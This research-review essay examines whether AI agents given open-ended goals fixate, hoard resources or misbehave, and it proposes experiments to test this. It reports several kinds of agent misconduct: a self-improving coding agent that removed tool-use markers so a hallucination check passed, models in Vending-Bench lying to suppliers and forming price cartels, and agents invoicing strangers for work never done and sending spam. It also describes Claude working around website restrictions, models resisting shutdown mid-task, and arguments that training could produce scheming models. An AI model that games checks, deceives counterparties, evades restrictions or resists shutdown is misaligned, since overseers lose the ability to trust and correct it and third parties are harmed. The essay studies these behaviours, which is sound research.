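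### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

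DeepMind (2020) explains this as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to its real goal. These rewards can change which behaviour is best. A safer kind of shaping rewards the agent for moving forward and subtracts the same amount for moving back, so going round in a circle adds nothing to its total.

The agent could keep scoring in the lagoon because the supply of targets was endless. If each target had given points only once, the agent would have had to leave to score more. But it couldn't use the points for anything, so the boat race is evidence about flawed scores and provides little evidence about whether agents gather resources.

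### Locking away the ramps

Agents took control of resources in a game with a short time limit. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps they could move or lock in place. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. In each later step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. Excluding a penalty for leaving the play area, an agent's total was therefore between −144 and 144.

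| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The hiders were not rewarded for handling objects, but they locked up boxes they had no use for to keep the seekers from using them. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a single hider did. This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents denying resources to others. They did it because they were competing, even though their score was bounded and they had a deadline.

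The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the final stage. Although every game was finite, the agents went further because each team's improvement gave the other a new problem to solve.

OpenAI also describes curious agents in the same world, which earned reward for reaching arrangements they had rarely seen. They moved objects without any obvious purpose, and did less with them as the number of possible arrangements grew. So the endless reward led to less control over resources than the finite game did. But the curious agents also had no opponents to beat, so the comparison can't show whether the endless reward or the lack of opponents made the difference.

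Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

### An endless supply of tasks

Other researchers had a program invent new tasks. The program in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) created obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. Solving one course could prepare a walker for a harder one. The walkers learned to cross many courses that they couldn't learn through direct training or through a planned series of easier courses.

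*Enhanced POET* (2020) explains that inventing new tasks is useful because running an algorithm for longer gains nothing once it has solved its task. It also points out that the original POET world was limited and that nobody had a general measure of open-ended progress, which made it hard to tell whether a system was still making progress.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a large collection of simulated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents learned from the best agent of the previous one, and the researchers revised their measure of success along the way. The final agents did reasonably well on a wide range of games they hadn't trained on, and failed completely only on a few that people couldn't do either. AdA, whose novelty eventually levelled off, trained in a later version of XLand.

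These experiments are good evidence that training on varied tasks makes agents more capable. They don't show what an agent with an endless goal would do, because each task ended and the agents could keep only what they had learned.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the same idea to coding agents. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. The agent rewrites the program around its language model, including its tools, instructions and workflow. The model itself stays the same, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

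The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
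4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned to edit single lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

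Two control experiments help explain the gains. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Some ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, much as the robots in novelty search had to move away from the exit before they could reach it.

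The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system hadn't used during its search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

The objective was open-ended, but the experiment was tightly constrained. The agents ran in isolated environments with strict time limits, and they could not change the archive or how the system chose parents. They accumulated better tools but had no way to acquire more computers. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether a longer one would have kept producing gains.

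### Removing the markers

When its records grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result as ordinary text without running the test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, adds that the agent later read these invented results and took them as evidence that its code worked.

The developers asked the system to fix the problem. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its program added markers to the record, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for not imitating tools, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout. The developers hid the checking code from the agents and ran 150 rounds.

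One agent honestly scored 1.67 out of 2.0, partly by removing false reports from its output. Another reached the perfect score after only two changes, but it still falsely reported using tools. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing. The developers caught this because the archive records every change.

It isn't clear that the agent meant to cheat. It couldn't see the checking code, and a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. But the system favours high scores however they are achieved, so an accidental change that gets past the check will spread as readily as a deliberate trick. The developers found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code, which suggests that some of it wasn't accidental.

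The tampering is evidence that strong selection for a flawed measure is dangerous, as the results on over-optimisation would predict. It doesn't show that an endless objective caused it, because the score had an upper limit that an agent could reach.

### Self-improving agents in 2026

Later systems let agents edit more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent followed a human-written procedure for turning its test results into a proposed change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure as well.

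Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran this system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once and repeated the experiment five times. The typical score for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a system designed by people. Part of that gain was trivial, since the original agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The typical score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these jobs did nearly as well, and the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers say their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

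Improvement can also stop because the test is too easy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found that their search stalled when they kept the same evaluator, because eventually all the candidates looked equally good. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves the evaluators along with the agents. It keeps each evaluator fixed for a while, then replaces it if a challenger agrees better with examples whose answers are known. After a replacement, it deletes the old evaluator's scores.

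They tested the system on writing research papers, with a panel of four AI reviewers as judges:

| How the writer developed | Computing used (millions of tokens) | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 42.5 | 21.8% |
| Improving evaluator | 44.6 | 38.8% |
| Improving evaluator, longer search | 221.8 | 40.5% |

The improving evaluator made a large difference, but using five times as much computing then added less than two percentage points. The panel also consisted entirely of AI systems, so the writers may have learned partly what AI reviewers tend to favour. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the paper on the system, argues that AI can't exceed what fixed tests allow unless its evaluation evolves automatically. But the known answers used to keep the evaluators accurate also limit what they can learn to recognise.

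Removing those fixed points would be risky. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended a self-modifying system becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it keeps improving instead of degenerating.

### Comparing an endless goal with a finite one

These experiments rarely isolate the effect of an endless goal. Most of them also gave agents little to gather:

| Experiment | What had no fixed end | What the agent could gather | Main result |
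|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity in games | The reward for novelty | A few keys and other objects | More able, with some fixation and risk-taking |
| Boat race | The supply of targets | Points | Stuck in a profitable loop |
| Hide-and-seek | The rivalry between teams | Boxes and ramps | Locked up what opponents could use |
| POET and XLand | The supply of tasks | Nothing that lasted beyond a task | More able |
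| Darwin Gödel Machine | The search for better agents | Better code and tools | More able, with some cheating |

The evidence that endless rewards can lead to fixation is fairly good, because it comes from several kinds of agent. The evidence for and against hoarding is weak. An agent steering a boat around a lagoon can't buy a second boat, so we can't infer from its failure to do so what it would do in an economy.

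A recent experiment on another question shows how a fair comparison could work. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave the same coding agent the same six tasks and time limits, and changed only a short statement of values in its instructions. They ran each version ten times per task, including one control with no values statement and another with irrelevant text of about the same length. Overall, values that favoured bold changes raised the agent's scores on hidden tests, and values that favoured caution lowered them. On one programming-contest problem, every run with bold values scored higher than every run with cautious values.

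The same design could test endless goals. Suppose an agent mines ore, builds machines and delivers n units of a product, in a world where other agents also need ore. Researchers could give otherwise identical agents these objectives:

| Score | Can the agent complete it? | Does the score have an upper limit? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/100, up to a maximum of 1 | Yes, at 100 units | Yes | 1,000 steps |
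| n/(n + 100) | No | Yes | 1,000 steps |
| n | No | No | 1,000 steps |
| n | No | No | 10,000 steps |

Each row changes one property of the row above. The second objective removes the point of completion, the third removes the upper limit, and the fourth lengthens the horizon. The researchers could then repeat all four in a world where extra machines don't raise output, to see how much the results depend on what resources can do.

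The world would need some randomness, such as machines that break down, because otherwise the second and third scores rank every plan in the same order. The researchers would also have to adjust the size of the rewards, since learning algorithms can respond to size alone. The game should continue after the hundredth unit so they can see what an agent does once it has finished. Shutdown should permanently end the agent's reward, unlike death in the curiosity experiments. The researchers could measure how much ore each agent holds beyond what it can use, how much it takes from others, and whether it interferes with the off switch.

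Detecting rare behaviour would require many runs. If none of five agents hoards, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 10% would take about 30 runs of each version, again with no hoarding. Many of the experiments with learning agents used three to five.

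## How language-model agents behave when the goal has no end

A language-model agent could get an endless goal from its instructions or from its training. Anyone can give an agent such a goal by typing "make as much money as possible" and leaving it running. It is less clear whether a model could learn one from training that consists mostly of limited tasks.

### Where an endless goal could come from

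Some training tasks can never be completed. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, another minute of engagement would always earn more reward, just as the boat in CoastRunners could always hit another target. Models also learn from human writing, which describes many people who want ever more money or influence. A model that played such a character while controlling real tools would in effect have the character's goals.

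Training on finite tasks might also produce endless goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a developer who trains a model to collect gold coins in separate episodes. A model whose goal is coins in the current episode will behave the same as one whose goal is coins for all time, unless an episode offers a chance to give up coins now for more later. Without such chances, training can't favour either goal. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits by default. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, its goal may still be for someone to solve it after the time runs out.

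In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann similarly expect capable models to learn some goals that apply over long periods, on large scales and in situations unlike their training.

*Scheming AIs* also gives reasons to doubt this. Training never directly rewards concern for what happens after an episode, and it penalises that concern whenever it lowers the reward within the episode. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score nothing. A developer can also offer the coin collector the trade and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that understands this and wants coins for all time might turn the trade down to protect its goal from correction.

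Training might push a model's goal further into the future. A model that wants something in the distant future has a reason to score well now, so that its developers don't change its goal. But training works through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith compares this to slightly changing a few brain connections to turn someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into someone devoted to the far future. That seems impossible, but many people once thought the same about the evolution of the eye.

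*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines a trained system's "mesa-objective" as the objective it actually uses in its planning. This can differ from both the objective its developers trained it on and the one its behaviour appears to serve, so a model that completes finite tasks might still have an endless mesa-objective. That seems unlikely for now, because such an objective would have to do better in training than simpler habits and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

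Sceptics can also point out that developers train current models to be helpful, a goal with no natural end, yet the models answer the question and stop. They rarely seem to keep working just to become surer that they have finished. One reply is that models stop because they lose track during long jobs, so a more capable model with the same values might carry on. Tests that last for hundreds of steps give some idea of what happens when a model does carry on.

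### Drifting away from a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks that require moderation. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. The rewards were listed separately for each part of the task, without a total.

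| Task | Can there be too much? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a stock that regrows | Yes, heavy harvesting slows regrowth | One model took too little, the other too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Yes | Often pushed one far above its target |
| Build up two totals evenly | No, but each further unit earns less | Often built up only one |

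In the two-target task, the model gained a point for every unit it consumed. Once a quantity was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the gap. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within ten units of their targets for nine steps. By step 30, one was 301 units above its target. The model then consumed 15 units of it, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept increasing the amount this way, with few breaks, until it consumed 325 in one step. It gained 325 points for that step's consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

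Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken such behaviour to a "runaway optimiser", but an agent maximising those rewards would have stopped consuming. Numbers that rise by five at a time look more like a model continuing a pattern in its own history, which is one explanation they suggest. They also suggest that models fall back on a habit of maximising, or that training taught them to add rewards together in a way that favours pursuing one goal over balancing several.

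Results on the last task were similar. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units per step fairly evenly at first, then put all ten into the first total for the final 90 steps. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, it earned about 254 points from harvesting, while an even split would have earned about 337. It also lost more than 21,000 points for the imbalance.

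Adding a hint about the need for balance improved the results, but in one run GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total from the sixth step on. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that switch to this behaviour usually don't recover.

GPT-4o mini had the opposite problem in the harvesting task, where it took too little. When the stock was at its maximum of 20, the model could have taken five units at every step without reducing the stock, but it cycled through two, three and four. The same model could therefore take far too much in one task and too little in another, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to take more.

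Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and both models they tested date from 2024. Still, their experiments are good evidence that a model can understand a limit, follow it for a while and then stop following it. A homeostatic goal written into a prompt therefore protects less well than the same goal in an agent that reliably maximises its score.

### Told to make money

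*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly. It compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. In early experiments, a model told to make money also tried to copy itself, which wasn't part of the task. This suggests that some models can find the kind of subgoal Omohundro predicted, but not that they would succeed in pursuing it.

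The testing company Andon Labs has run longer experiments. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. Over the course of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, the model finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it. The model is told to maximise its bank balance over the year, and only that balance counts towards its score.

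The benchmark's score has no upper limit, so no balance is ever enough, but the job ends after a year. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes gathering resources attractive in theory, because the agent manages one machine rather than building an ever larger business.

Early models often failed at basic tasks. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run on the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the model tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and later sent an "emergency" email protesting fees charged after the closure. It decided to stop after about 18 simulated days, although the goal gave it no reason to.

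By September 2026 the best models were making a steady profit. The balances below are averages over several solo runs. Some of the behavior was seen in the "arena", where models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
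| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

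All these models had the same goal, and the one that made the most money never lied. So an instruction to maximise profit doesn't always lead to deception, and a model can score highly without it. Some models seem to earn less by behaving better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and gave up their other deceptive practices, but also performed worse. This comparison can't show that honesty caused the lower profit, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

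The clearest attempt to gain power came from another Claude model, Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Such cartels don't always hold. In a game against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

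Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading about the benchmark. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may cheat them more readily than it would cheat real ones, or behave unusually well because it thinks someone is watching.

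In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of the five models tested did worse than a simple set of rules for controlling stock. A model's failure to gather resources in such tests may therefore only reflect poor planning.

### Real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it instead invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them.

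The agents used reckless methods, but almost every one chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A true maximiser with an unlimited goal and two days left would have kept looking for something profitable to do, unless it expected every available action to lose money.

After its simulations, Andon Labs ran *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

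| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. The ranking therefore rewarded caution over 77 hours, even though the score had no upper limit. A longer test might have rewarded early investment, as a later deadline did in the factory example.

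### When the job is finite

Agents with ordinary, limited jobs misbehave too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that some models resisted being shut down in the middle of a task and gave finishing it as their reason. This fits Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

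These cases show that an endless goal isn't necessary for such behaviour, but they don't show that finite goals are equally risky. Nobody has counted how often the same model gets round restrictions under each kind of goal. An agent with a finite job also has less reason to continue once it finishes, while one told to make as much money as possible can keep meeting new obstacles.

### The goal, the wording or the training

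An instruction such as "make as much money as possible, at all costs" combines an unlimited goal with permission to ignore everything else. Either could lead a model to break rules, and so could training that rewarded it for finishing tasks and rarely for giving up. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

BioBlue added a hint to the prompt while keeping the task and the model the same, which isolates the effect of wording. Telling the models to keep a balance helped, so some of the failures came from how the prompt described the task. But the hint only clarified the goal, so this comparison doesn't cover prompts that urge a model to succeed whatever the consequences.

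*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that a model that protects living things in a simple dilemma may sacrifice them when its instructions include a quota, a threat to decommission it, or a single metric as the only objective. A model can meet a quota, so this kind of pressure doesn't require an endless goal.

Losses can also put pressure on agents. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of businesses in a simulated economy, where many went bankrupt. Agents chose different tools when they needed to recover losses, and the tools that could help them recover were often harmful, such as dark-web services. Recovering a loss is a finite aim, although the agents' overall job, making money, had no end point.

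Slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, cited by Pihlakas and colleagues, come closest to testing the effect of the goal itself. Models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes. An agent that can raise its target after reaching it has no fixed stopping point, like the satisficers whose aspirations rise after success. But the models that chose their targets could also choose their bets, and larger bets alone might explain the bankruptcies.

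Evidence about training comes mainly from comparing models. Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same goal in the same words, so the large differences in honesty must come mostly from the models, though chance also affects each run. He and colleagues compared two broad kinds of training, but the models also differed in other ways. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training that rewards persistence. To do so, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, reward only one for stopping at a restriction, and give both the same instructions.

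None of these experiments tests the same model on both a finite and an unlimited version of the same job. Researchers could do this with Vending-Bench 2 by telling a model either to reach a balance of $5,000 or to make as much money as possible. They could add "at all costs" to the instructions in half the runs of each version. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104, so 30 runs of each of the four combinations would cost about $12,500. As in the proposed mining test, the simulation should continue after the model reaches its target.
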